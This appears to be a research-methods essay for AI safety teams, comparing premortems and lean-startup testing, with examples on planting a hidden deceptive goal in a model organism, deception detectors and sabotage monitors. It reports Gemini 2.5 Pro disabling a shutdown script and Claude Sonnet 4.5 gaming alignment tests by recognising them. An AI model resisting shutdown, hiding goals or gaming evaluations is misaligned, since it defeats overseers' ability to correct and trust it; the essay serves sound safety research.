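Suppose a team of four has twelve weeks to compare methods of auditing, which means investigating a model to find out whether it has a hidden goal. Audits of an ordinary model are hard to score because nobody knows the right answer, so the team plans to choose a goal and train a model organism to have it. The model should steer people towards a made-up company called Norvane whenever it gives advice, and deny doing so.

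The team plans to write 5,000 training conversations, train an openly available model on them and recruit twelve auditors who don't know the goal. Six auditors will only chat with the model. The other six will also have tools for reading its internal activity, and the team hopes to show that these tools help.

In a premortem, the leader announces that the twelve weeks are over and there is no paper. The reasons people then give can easily be too vague to test. Process Excellence Network, a trade site, reproduces a list from a real session that includes "Poor planning" and "Fear of change". The team therefore has to turn each reason into a claim specific enough that some result would show it to be false.

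| Reason for the failure | Assumption the team can test |
|---|---|
| The model never picked up the goal | On new questions, the trained model recommends Norvane more often than the original model does |
| It learned a slogan instead of a goal | It also favours Norvane in tasks unlike its training conversations, such as summarising product reviews |
| It confessed when someone asked | It denies the goal in nearly all of 50 differently worded direct questions |
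| Everyone found the goal in ten minutes | Most auditors who only chat with the model fail to find the goal in a day |
| Nobody found the goal | Some auditors with the tools find it in a day |
| Training damaged the model, and its odd answers gave it away | It does about as well as the original model on ordinary tasks |
| The auditors dropped out | Twelve suitable people will each give a day |
| Reviewers said a planted goal is nothing like a real one | A method that finds the planted goal can also find goals that models acquire by accident |

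One person also writes that a bigger lab published first. The team can search for similar published work, but it can't test what others will publish in the next twelve weeks, so it leaves this reason off the list.

The team can deal with two of the eight without planning a separate test. It has trained similar models before without damaging them, so it will compare the scores when the new model is ready. It can find out whether auditors are available by sending some emails that afternoon.

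Several of the others overlap. If the model favours Norvane while summarising reviews, it has picked up the goal, so one check covers the first two rows. A model that confesses will also be easy for the chatting auditors to catch. If everyone or nobody found the goal, both groups of auditors would get the same score, which would ruin the comparison. The project needs a goal that auditors usually miss in conversation but can sometimes find with the tools.

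That leaves three assumptions:

- Training gives the model a goal that carries over to new kinds of task.
- The goal is hard enough to find by chatting, but not too hard to find with the tools.
- A planted goal resembles an accidental one closely enough for the results to matter.

The team can roughly check the first two with a few hundred conversations, a small model and a colleague who doesn't know the goal. It can use the ratio rule to decide which to check first. The third is harder, because testing it directly would require a model with a known accidental goal.

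At this stage the team could also make its plan too safe. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that some participants may use them to water down a plan to remove all risk, leaving little or no upside. For example, the hidden-goal team could have the model praise Norvane in every reply to make sure that the model learns its goal and that the tools find it. The auditors who chat with the model would then find the goal as well, and the team would learn nothing about the tools.

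### Working backwards from success

The team can also list assumptions by writing down the claim it hopes to publish and asking what must be true for it to hold. Here, the claim might be that auditors who can read a model's internal activity find hidden goals more often than auditors who only chat with it. This requires the model to have the goal and hide it, which the premortem already covered. Nobody in the premortem mentioned that the two groups of auditors must also be equally skilled and large enough to tell a real difference from luck.

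The small number of auditors is a serious problem. Suppose five of the six auditors with tools find the goal, and only two of the six without them do. If the tools made no difference, the seven successful auditors would be equally likely to be any seven of the twelve. There are 792 ways to choose seven, and 96 of them include at least five from the group with tools. So a gap at least this large in the tools' favour would happen by chance about one time in eight. Even such an impressive result would be weak evidence, so the emails should go to many more people.

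Working backwards is more systematic than a premortem because the team goes through the conditions for its claim instead of relying on someone to feel worried. But it produces a long list of conditions, most of which are safe. It also starts from an imagined success, which may do little to reduce overconfidence. In the experiment by Keysor and colleagues, only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did an unrelated task. The comparison is loose, because the students who imagined success explained why a plan had succeeded and did not list what it required, but it gives teams some reason to do the premortem first.

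### Refuting the plan by argument

Researchers can rule out some assumptions before running an experiment. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says he tries harder and earlier than other people he knows to show that his ideas can't work. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason. After a couple of weeks, he already had all the data he needed to see this.

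An argument can rule out many versions of an approach at once. Steinhardt gives the example of a plan with three steps and ten ways to do each, which makes 1,000 combinations. If the steps depend on one another, a failed experiment may eliminate only the combination it tested. A good argument that no version of the first step can provide what the second needs would eliminate all 1,000.

Mathematicians can test a plan for a proof by looking for counterexamples. Suppose someone wants to prove that A implies C by showing that A implies B and that B implies C. A single case in which A is true and B is false shows that this plan won't work, even if A does imply C. The researcher then knows to look for a different proof and doesn't have to give up the result.

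The hidden-goal team can apply the same reasoning to the assumption it couldn't easily test. It hopes to argue that a method which finds the planted goal can detect goals, and that a method which can detect goals will also find accidental ones. To challenge the first step, the team looks for a method that would find the planted goal by detecting something other than a goal. The training conversations mention Norvane thousands of times, so a tool might detect only that the name is unusually prominent inside the model. It would give the same result for a model that had read a lot about Norvane but had no goal involving it.

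The team can fix this by training a second model on conversations that mention Norvane just as often but never steer anyone towards it. An auditing method then has to tell the two models apart. Working this out takes perhaps an hour and changes what the team needs to write, so it is worth doing before anyone starts on the 5,000 conversations. The comparison removes one clear way the results could be meaningless, though it doesn't prove that planted goals resemble accidental ones.

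Steinhardt sets a high standard for ruling out an idea. Losing motivation after a few failed attempts doesn't meet it, and neither does a feeling that the idea won't work. He treats pessimism as a good reason to look for a solid argument against the idea, and if he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

In *My research methodology* (2021), alignment theorist Paul Christiano describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system safely and looking for a plausible story in which that proposal goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes the proposal, even if the story isn't the most likely outcome. This suits his aim of finding methods that work even in bad cases, and it lets him reject many ideas without building anything.

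The same standard would end almost every empirical project, because anyone can tell a plausible story in which an experiment fails. For instance, the model trained to promote Norvane could plausibly confess the first time someone asks. That possibility is a reason to spend an afternoon questioning a rough version of the model, but not enough reason to abandon the project.

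## What research can borrow from the lean startup

Startup founders also make plans that depend on untested assumptions. The best-known advice for them comes from the entrepreneur Eric Ries, whose book *The Lean Startup* (2011) took methods Toyota had developed to reduce waste in its factories and applied them to starting a company.

### From the smallest product to the smallest test

Ries calls the beliefs that a startup's plan depends on leap-of-faith assumptions. The most important are usually that customers will find the product valuable and that new customers will keep discovering it. To test these beliefs, founders build a minimum viable product, the version that lets them learn from customers with the least effort. They measure how customers respond and learn whether to carry on or to "pivot", which means changing a basic part of the plan, such as the product or the intended customers.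 Then they repeat this build-measure-learn loop. IESE, a business school, describes the central idea as systematically identifying and testing a venture's key hypotheses.

Founders can follow the loop and still avoid the test that matters. In *Minimum Viable Hypothesis* (2011), one of the people behind a software startup called Rabu explains how it ran out of money. The founders' plan assumed that programmers wanted a tool for working with the sponsors of their projects, and that enough of them would pay to have it customised. They tested this once, with a web page that did well, and then started building. When their target market didn't respond, they decided the product had been too minimal and added to it. They kept finding the same lack of interest and blaming the product. The author now thinks their target market didn't care much about the problem.

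The author recommends building a product only as a last resort. Founders should pick their riskiest assumption about the market and decide what result would convince them to abandon that market. They should then find the smallest test that could produce that result, and write down what counts as a pass or a fail before running it. Rik Higham similarly proposed in 2016 that a riskiest assumption test should replace the minimum viable product. The Rabu founder admits that the purpose of a minimum viable product was always to test assumptions, but people who set out to make a product tend to spend their time on the product.

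Other founders keep the older name but use it for a process. They identify their riskiest assumption, run the smallest experiment that would test it, and repeat both steps after every result. Suppose someone wants to sell software that plans delivery routes for bakeries. The riskiest assumption may be that bakers find route planning a nuisance, which the founder can check by visiting ten bakeries with a sketch of the screen. If they do, the founder can test whether they would pay by planning routes by hand for three of them and charging for it. If they pay, the founder can advertise a one-page website to find out whether bakers elsewhere are interested too. The founder can run all three tests before writing any software.

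### Research velocity

Michael Bernstein teaches researchers a similar method in *Velocity in Research*, a lecture for a Stanford computer science course. He splits research into two skills. "Vectoring" means identifying the project's biggest current risk, and "velocity" means reducing that risk quickly. Liu and Gillespie, who later taught the course, adapted his slides under the same title. Their version traces the idea to rapid prototyping in design and doesn't mention the lean startup, so designers and founders may have reached the advice in Ries's loop separately. People in AI safety also know the method. The commenter on Perez's tips who doubted that Steinhardt's approach suits deep learning preferred Bernstein's, because it encourages researchers to try many distinct ideas.

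To choose a vector, students list their untested hunches and risky decisions and map each one by its importance and uncertainty. Liu and Gillespie, in *Vectoring in Research*, tell them to pick the most critical question and narrow it until they can make progress on it in a week or two. The map has no axis for time, so it is cruder than the ratio rule, but the time limit stops students from starting with a test that takes months. Shrinking a question's setting is not enough to narrow it. For example, a student who wants to know whether ordinary people do much of the trolling online gains little by asking the same question about a single news site.

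The student then separates the core of the question from its periphery. The core is what the student must do to get an answer, and the periphery is everything they can fake, assume or try on a small subset. In one of the course's examples, a project hired online freelancers, who were often less skilled than their profiles claimed. The researchers suspected that a one-hour starter task would identify the good ones. They wrote a few tasks by hand, posted them as jobs and judged the results themselves, without building anything into their software. They waited until afterwards to ask whether this could work for hundreds of people.

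Another project used an algorithm that tries out different ways of organising a team, such as with or without a hierarchy, and gradually settles on what works. The researchers doubted that it would settle quickly enough to be useful. They ran it on simulated teams, using invented but roughly plausible figures for how much each team would benefit from each arrangement, and it settled quickly enough. This was a reasonable first test because it could have ended the project before they recruited anyone, but the result was only as reliable as the invented figures.

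A team that fakes part of an experiment to save time can end up faking the part it most needs to test. In the course's machine-learning example, a team wants to know whether a model that connects images, text and sound will learn better embeddings (numerical summaries of its inputs) if it sees two frames from each video. After two weeks, the team is still downloading videos. Liu and Gillespie advise it to modify the model first, using blank frames made of zeros, then try one real video, and download the rest last. This lets the team start testing its code, but blank frames can only show whether the modified model runs, not whether a second frame helps. If the team doubts the benefit more than the code, it should get a small set of real videos and compare one frame with two. Miranda (2026), who also teaches the course's methods, words the rule more carefully, asking for the cheapest experiment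 that "actually answers" the question.

Bernstein also gives his students a warning that founders rarely hear, that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which nothing works. Students tend to give up after about a week in it, convinced that they have found a fatal flaw, and switch to a new project that will have a swamp too. The Rabu founders made the opposite mistake and carried on too long. The advice to persist through a swamp is compatible with the advice to drop a failing product early, because a week of failed attempts is weak evidence that a method can't work, while customers repeatedly ignoring a product is good evidence that they don't want it. Researchers working on language models may still have more reason than most to leave a swamp, since the field moves fast and often has easier related problems.

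### What happened when founders learned to test

Founders, unlike researchers, have randomised trials of a method for testing ideas. Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues ran the first in Milan in 2016 and published it in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They gave 116 Italian startups ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible, also taught a randomly chosen group of them to work like scientists, and followed all 116 for about a year.

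About 80% of the training was the same for both groups, including the value of experiments and the possibility of pivoting, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research. All the founders learned to use interviews, surveys and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of nine parts of a business, such as its customers and costs. The treated founders also had to develop a theory of why those parts would fit together and create value. They derived predictions from the theory, designed tests that could prove the predictions wrong, and revised their beliefs based on the results. The control group could use the tools however they liked.

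*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) describes a founder in the treatment group who sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a specific problem, so he predicted that solutions would sell better than products. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and left the others as ordinary products. He reported that the cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and that memory cards grew to a third of his business. He had to change only some advertisements, and he knew beforehand which result would count against his theory. However, this is his own account, and he doesn't say how similar the cards were otherwise.

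The same 2024 paper adds three trials to the original one, for a total of 759 firms. The researchers followed most of the firms for up to 16 months, and the London firms for nine. In the table, p is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the extra training made no difference.

| Trial | Firms | Change in the chance of closing | Change in revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.65) | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) |
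| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.04) | +€1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.08) | +€3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.04) | +€12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The effect on closures is the most convincing. About a third of the firms abandoned their projects during the study, and treated founders were more likely to do so in every trial. They also did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. The researchers count this as a benefit because founders who drop a hopeless idea can spend their money on something better. But nobody knows how the abandoned projects would have turned out, so some of the extra closures may have been mistakes. The researchers think the training made founders more doubtful and raised the standard an idea had to meet, which would end some good projects as well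 as bad ones. The closures therefore don't fully support the researchers' claim, in a summary for Innovation Growth Lab, that the first trial showed a lower risk of both continuing bad projects and dropping good ones.

Higher revenue would be some reassurance that founders weren't dropping their best ideas, but this result depends heavily on one firm. That firm earned about €1.49 million, while many others earned nothing. Each group had about 380 firms, so that firm alone raised its group's average by roughly €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect.

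The results on pivoting are harder to interpret. The first trial found that treated founders made more radical changes of course, but a working paper on all four trials, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published version found no clear effect on the number of changes, but treated founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two. Camuffo and colleagues take this to mean that a theory helps founders choose a better direction when they change. That is plausible, but a finding that has changed this much needs another trial, preferably by other researchers, since three of the four from the first trial also worked on the replication.

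The trials don't show that testing the riskiest assumption first is better than testing in some other order. Neither group's training centred on ranking assumptions by risk and time, and both groups learned to run cheap tests. The treated group added a theory and a set of predictions, so research teams have some evidence for borrowing that practice. The deception-detector team, for example, could write down that a lying model represents the truth internally while saying something else. If so, the detector should flag lies and ignore honest mistakes, which the team can check on a few dozen transcripts. Without the theory, the team might have checked only whether the detector's overall score was high.

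Researchers may gain less from this than founders did, since most researchers have already learned to form hypotheses. Camuffo and colleagues cite a large survey in which entrepreneurs often failed to take even the lowest-cost steps to find out what their ideas were worth. Even so, the training raised founders' average score by only about 0.3 on a five-point scale of how scientifically they made decisions.

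### Looking under the streetlight

The best-known objection to the lean startup is that cheap tests steer founders towards small ideas. *Lean startup and the business model*, by Felin, Gambardella and colleagues, compares the method to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Founders who expect to test everything on customers within weeks will favour products that customers can understand at once. These tend to be minor improvements that other founders can easily think of too. The most valuable ideas depend on a view of the future that few people share yet, so customers are poor judges of them.

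They think pivoting doesn't solve this, because a founder who starts with an ordinary idea is unlikely to reach a radical one through small corrections. They want founders to begin with a theory of what would be valuable and why, use it to decide what to look for, and only then design experiments, which may be expensive. For early evidence, they suggest checking whether the founder can persuade people to leave well-paid jobs and join the company.

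Felin and colleagues rely mostly on argument and anecdotes, such as that of the disk-drive maker Seagate, which listened to its customers while some of its employees foresaw the industry's next change and left to start a rival. They also cite Camuffo's first trial, on which Gambardella worked. Its results favour starting with a theory, but it didn't measure how original the ideas were, so it can't show that cheap tests make ideas smaller. Felin and colleagues accept that such tests suit some products, particularly improvements to existing ones, and that the best approach probably varies by industry and technology.

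Defenders reply that the lean startup is meant to reduce uncertainty about an idea the founder already has, not to generate ideas. They add that new kinds of business can emerge during the experiments. This answers the complaint that the method doesn't supply a theory. It does less to answer the streetlight problem, because a founder who plans to run a quick test may choose an idea that is easy to test quickly. The debate continues in *A scientific method for startups* (2024), which responds to a 2023 article by Blank and Eckhardt on the lean startup and again argues that theory should guide the experiments.

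Part of the objection matters less in research. Competitors can copy a startup's obvious idea and take the profits, but an obvious safety technique that works is useful to everyone, although its inventors may lose the credit. The streetlight problem remains, since a team could drift towards questions it can answer in an afternoon with today's models. Within a single project, the team can guard against this by choosing an important question first, then looking for the easiest way to test the assumptions behind it.

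### Customers and findings

A founder who changes the product ten times and then finds buyers has a business, because the earlier failures don't make the buyers' money any less real. But when a researcher gets a good result only after changing the question ten times, the result may be due to chance.

Suppose the deception-detector team compares its detector with the baseline on ten kinds of lie, and the detector has no real advantage on any of them. If each comparison independently has a 5% chance of looking like a win through luck, the chance of at least one apparent win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team pivots to a kind of lie where the detector seemed to win and publishes that result, the finding will be false. The team's mistake would be to use the same data to choose the question and to answer it. Exploring is fine, and Nanda says a project should begin that way. If the team repeats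 the one successful comparison on fresh transcripts, the chance of a false finding drops from 40% to about 2%, because the detector would have to win by luck twice. The team should also report in the paper that it tried ten kinds of lie.

Founders can also be fooled by luck. Rabu's successful web page seems to have been a false pass, but the founders found out when people didn't use the product. A false research result has no such built-in check and may go unnoticed until someone tries to reproduce it.

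The founder and the research team also need to convince different people. The bakery founder can stop after ten discouraging visits because nobody else has to agree with the decision. A research team can decide just as quickly how to spend its own time. But if it wants to tell other researchers that an approach doesn't work, it needs a fairer and more careful test, with a large enough sample and a serious attempt to make the approach succeed. The extra work can be worth doing because, while a failed startup has little to sell, a well-supported negative result can save other teams from trying the same approach.

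The biggest difference is that a founder can learn from customers whether a product works, while many safety projects aim to prevent harm from models that don't exist yet. If customers buy the product and keep using it, the founder has achieved much of what the company set out to do. A lie detector, however, could work on every model the team can obtain and still fail on a later one that represents its lies differently. Felin and colleagues point out that customers can't reliably judge radically new products either, but a founder can eventually launch the product and see. A safety team may not be able to find out safely, because the failure that reveals the problem could be the harm the team wanted to prevent.

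A safety project usually assumes that results on today's models will carry over to future ones, and no quick test can settle whether they will. The team can still test a weaker version of that assumption. If it is building a detector, for example, it can build it on an older model and try it, unchanged, on a newer one. If the detector fails, the team learns within days that it may not work for even one more generation of models. If it works, that is modest evidence, since the gap between two existing models may be much smaller than the gap between today's models and the ones the team is worried about.

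## Designing the cheapest test and deciding when to stop

Once a team has chosen an assumption to test, it needs a decisive test. If the assumption is false, a decisive test will probably produce a result that ends the project or changes its course. Suppose the deception-detector team trains a rough detector and finds that it does better than guessing. A detector that loses to the baseline would probably do better than guessing too, so this experiment was unlikely to stop the project, however little time it took.

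A quick test can be worth running even if it misses some false assumptions. If it catches a false assumption with probability s, its chance of stopping the project is q × s, and the team can rank it by qs/c. The detector team estimated a 40% chance that the labels were bad and planned a 2-day check, which scores 0.2 per day. Someone could first spend an hour reading transcripts. If they would spot 70% of bad datasets and never reject a good one, the reading scores 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ 0.125, or 2.24 per day, counting an hour as an eighth of a working day.

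If the hour of reading reveals no problem with the dataset, the chance that its labels are bad falls from 40% to about 17%. The 2-day check then scores only 0.08 per day, less than the baseline comparison's 0.1, so the comparison should come next. The whole change lowers the expected total from 14 days to about 13.4, which is enough to justify the hour of reading.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a quick and decisive test. Nanda's team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation.

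The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and the model seemed confused about how to both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When they added a line to the prompt saying that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A model determined to keep running should have still resisted at least some of the time. The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction can override, but the team answered its question without the more laborious tools for looking inside a model.

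### A test for each kind of assumption

To check that a behaviour exists, a team can run the model on varied prompts and read the replies. One clear example is enough. If none of the replies show the behaviour, deciding when to stop is harder and depends on how rare the behaviour could be while still being useful to the project.

To check a measurement, a team needs some cases where it already knows the answer. A team building a monitor for evaluation awareness, for example, could tell the model in half of the prompts that it is in a test. If the measure of awareness gives the same readings for both halves, the team has learned in an afternoon that the measure doesn't work. A difference between the halves is less conclusive, because the measure might only be responding to the word "test".

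A suddenly perfect score is a good reason to check the measurement again. Anthropic's alignment tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a misalignment rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to partly suppress its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

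To check that a method beats its baseline, a team should run the baseline before building the method. Nanda's team tries simple things first, such as prompting the model or reading its reasoning, and designs a new method only if these fail. Its members admit that they are drawn to fancy techniques. They spent much of 2024 on one of them, sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

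The baseline also needs reasonable tuning. If the team spends three weeks tuning its detector and five minutes writing a prompt for the second model, the detector may perform better only because the team worked on it more. Spending an hour improving that prompt would test the assumption better than spending another week on the detector.

Relevance is the hardest to test, but the team can start by asking, as Google DeepMind does of every proxy task, whether succeeding at the task would really make them believe they were closer to the goal. If not, the team should choose another task before running anything. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that lies strategically. The detector team can check for this problem in about a day by writing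 twenty scenarios in which the model lies without admitting it. If the rough detector misses all twenty, it is detecting admissions, whatever its score on the original dataset.

### Leaving out the expensive parts

Many tests look like they need a lot of time or money because the team imagines running them on the finished system. The team can often leave out or fake most of that system and still get an answer.

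The simplest way to avoid wasted work is to inspect a small sample before building a full dataset. The hidden-goal team could write 50 of its 5,000 Norvane conversations first and read them all. If 40 of them recommend the company in nearly the same sentence, the model will probably learn to repeat that sentence, and the team can change its instructions before producing the other 4,950. If the dataset already exists, the team should sample it at random, because the first rows may all come from one source.

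#### Ceilings and baselines

A team can find out whether a component is worth building by substituting a stand-in that is given the right answers. Suppose the team wants to catch coding agents that sabotage the software they write. Its system has a search component, which finds the most suspicious step in a long record of the agent's work, and a judge, another language model that decides whether that step is sabotage. The search component would take a month to build. But the team planted the sabotage in its test records, so it can give the judge the right step directly. The resulting score is the best the system could get with a perfect search component.

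To interpret the ceiling, the team also needs a baseline. Suppose the judge catches 50% of the sabotage when it reads whole records without help. If it catches 55% when it is given the right step, with the same rate of false alarms, then even a perfect search would add only five points, and the team has saved a month. If it catches 95%, a good search component could help a great deal. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt recommends measuring both because together they show the range of possible performance.

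A low ceiling can be misleading if the team cheats in the wrong way. A judge given a single step out of context may miss sabotage that a longer excerpt would reveal. The team should try excerpts of several lengths before giving up.

The team learns little if it cheats on the component it is unsure about. Suppose it already trusts the judge but doubts that any program can find one bad step among thousands. Giving the judge the right step would skip the search, which is the part in doubt. A score of 95% would look like progress, but the project would be just as likely to fail as before. Steinhardt suggests that in such cases a researcher may want to cheat on everything except the uncertain component. Here, the team would write a crude search in a day or two and do the judging itself, by checking whether the planted step is among the search's top ten.

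#### Brute force

When a fast method is hard to write, a team can use slow code for the first test. Suppose the team wants to trace a model's bad behaviour to the training examples that caused it. A method that estimates this for millions of examples could take weeks to get right. The team could start by dividing a small training set into 20 groups and retraining a small model 20 times, leaving out a different group each time. At ten minutes per run, this takes less than three and a half hours.

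If the behaviour persists every time, perhaps no single part of the data causes it, and the fast method would have little to find. Or several groups might each be enough to cause it, which the team can check by leaving out more than one. If removing one group does eliminate the behaviour, the team can later use that result to debug the fast method, which should identify the same group. Steinhardt finds brute force most useful when the fast version is "routine but annoying" to write. If the team mainly doubts whether a fast estimate can ever be accurate, the slow version provides the right answers for comparison but doesn't resolve that doubt.

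#### Small models

Some training experiments fit on a single graphics processor (GPU) if the model is small enough. The hidden-goal team could train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a few hundred conversations and see within minutes whether it has begun to favour Norvane. For evaluation, Perez suggests in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* cutting a large test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300, about the fewest that gave clean trends in some of his earlier experiments.

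If the small model learns the goal, a larger one probably can too. A failure is harder to interpret, because the run may have been too short or the team may have chosen a bad learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The team should try several learning rates and at least a thousand conversations before concluding that the training doesn't work. Small models are also unsuitable for studying advanced abilities that only larger models may have, such as recognising that they are being tested.

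#### Best-of-N before reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes a lot of code and computing power, and a flaw in the reward function may only become obvious after the model has learned to exploit it. Best-of-N sampling can be used to look for such flaws with less code and computing power, because it requires no training. The team samples N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

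Suppose a team wants to make a model more honest by rewarding answers that a second model rates as honest. It can sample 100 answers to each of 50 questions and read the top-rated answer to each question. If these answers are vague and express doubt about everything, the second model is rewarding hedging, and reinforcement learning would teach the first model to hedge.

A larger N exposes rarer flaws. If one answer in a thousand uses a trick that always gets the highest score, the trick has a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 answers, so the team should see it in about five of the 50 winners. With only 8 answers per question, the team would expect to see it less than once across all 50. Perez regards 8 as an acceptable N and 100 as a great one. He adds that best-of-N often earns rewards as high as reinforcement learning does, or higher, so a team may not need to train at all. If it does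 train, it should keep reading the answers, because the model can learn tricks that were too rare to appear in the samples.

#### Perez's order of attempts

Perez tries methods in order from the least work to the most, and would skip a step only for a very strong reason. He begins in a chat window, rewording the prompt to correct the mistakes he sees. Next he adds up to ten ideal examples by hand, and then as many labelled examples as he can usefully fit in the prompt. If the results still aren't good enough, he tries best-of-N sampling and then supervised fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of what it should do). Reinforcement learning is generally his last resort. A team that wants a model to write realistic test scenarios, for instance, might get them from a prompt with five good examples, without any training. Perez developed this order for getting models to do something,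 and says it may not apply directly to other work, such as interpretability.

### How many empty runs are enough

Suppose the evaluation-awareness team runs a model 60 times and it never mentions being in a test. If it mentions this in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no mention in 60 runs is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or 4.6%. The team can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%. But if the true rate is 1%, the chance of 60 empty runs is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so the same result says little about a behaviour that rare. To get the chance below 5%, the team would need about 300 runs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%.

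For a behaviour with a low rate r, roughly 3/r runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This comes from setting (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance that the behaviour never appears in n runs, equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r. Seeing no examples in 20 replies is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, because a behaviour with a rate of 5% would not appear 36% of the time.

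The 4.6% is the chance of seeing nothing in 60 runs if the rate is 5%. The chance that the rate is 5% is a different figure, which also depends on what the team believed beforehand. If the team thought a 5% rate and a zero rate were equally likely, 60 runs without the behaviour would reduce the chance of the 5% rate from 50% to about 4%. A team that started out 90% sure of the 5% rate, perhaps because another group had reported it, should still give it a 29% chance after the same result. That team ought to check its set-up against the other group's before it gives up.

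The calculation can go wrong if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the model mentions a test in half of its replies to one prompt in ten, and in none of its replies to the other nine. The overall rate is still 5%. If the team runs 60 different prompts once each, it has a 4.6% chance of missing the behaviour. If it runs one prompt 60 times, it has a 90% chance of missing it, because it has probably picked one of the nine. Even six prompts with ten runs each would miss it 53% of the time. Running 60 different prompts is no harder than running one prompt 60 times, so the team should vary them.

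An unreliable measure also increases the number of runs needed. If the program that searches the replies finds only half of the mentions, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the team needs about 120 runs instead of 60. Reading 60 replies by hand may take less time than writing a better program.

The project usually determines which rate the team should care about. Suppose the team needs 200 examples to train its monitor and each run takes a minute. At a rate of 5%, it can expect to need 4,000 minutes of computing, or just under three days. At 1%, it would need about two weeks. If two weeks is too long, the project depends on a rate well above 1%, and 60 runs may be enough of a test.

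The same arithmetic shows how many labels to read. If 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a random sample of 20 transcripts has only a 1.2% chance of containing no wrong labels. An hour of reading is therefore a good way to detect serious labeling problems, but not a few errors.

### Writing the stopping criterion first

A team should write down what result would stop the project before it runs the test. Otherwise it can explain away almost any bad result. If a lie detector loses to the baseline, for example, the team can say that the transcripts were unusually easy, that the learning rate was wrong, or that the detector did win on one kind of lie. Some of these explanations may be correct, but the team thinks of them only after a bad result, and it would not have looked as hard for reasons to doubt a good one.

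A team may also continue because of the work it has already done. In principle it should ignore this work, because stopping won't bring it back. Suppose the detector team has spent 20 days on its pipeline when a rough result reduces its chance of success to 10%. If success would be worth 100 days of work, continuing is now worth 10 days on average. The team should stop if the pipeline needs another 17 days, but finish if it needs only 5. A project that is nearly done can therefore be worth finishing even with a poor chance of success, although people sometimes treat ignoring past work as a rule in favour of quitting.

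*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people make good decisions about when to stop. In the study, 240 business students acted as an executive dividing money between two parts of a company. Some had chosen earlier which part to fund, while others took over after somebody else had chosen. When the chosen part did badly, the students who had chosen it gave it far more of the new money than those who had inherited the choice. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

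Other researchers have struggled to repeat the finding. Michał Białek and two colleagues, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed the answers of 365 of them. They found no escalation, and participants put more money into whichever product was doing better. However, the researchers didn't ask participants to write a justification of their first choice. Staw's students had done so, and that might have made them more committed to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered attempt, reports partial support for Staw.

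There is better evidence that past spending affects decisions. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 measurements from earlier studies. In the 62 that concerned whether to continue a project, people who had spent more were more willing to go on, by about 0.44 standard deviations on average. This means that a random person from the high-spending group would be more willing to continue than a random person from the low-spending group about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger when a long time passed between the investment and the decision, as it often does in research. People who knew some economics were not reliably better at avoiding it.

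This tendency is moderate, and it varied a lot between studies. Roth and colleagues looked only at money, while a research team mostly spends its own time. Still, a team that has just spent a month on a pipeline should expect to be somewhat biased towards using it.

Writing down a criterion may not do much to correct this bias. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) reports experiments in which senior executives decided whether to keep a failing new product. Giving them better information or having them commit at launch to decision rules they had specified themselves did little to reduce their attachment to it. Committing them to a predetermined rule or bringing in a new person to decide worked best. The new person helped slightly more, but no method tested removed the bias completely.

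These were product launches, and the evidence on remedies is limited. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate a comparison of ways to reduce escalation, and that attempt failed. But a research team can get an outsider's decision in perhaps half an hour. It can ask its mentor to set the threshold, or agree with another team that each will decide when the other should stop. The outsider should see the criterion and the result, and hear about the month of work only if it affects how much remains to be done.

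Besides guarding against bias, writing the stopping criterion first helps the team check whether the test is decisive. If nobody can name a result that would make them stop, the test isn't decisive, and they can skip it.

Annie Duke, a former poker player who writes about decision-making, calls these conditions "kill criteria" in her book *Quit* (2022). She recommends that each one combine a state with a date, such as "if the detector hasn't beaten the baseline by 1 March, we stop". Without the date, the team can always argue that the detector needs more time.

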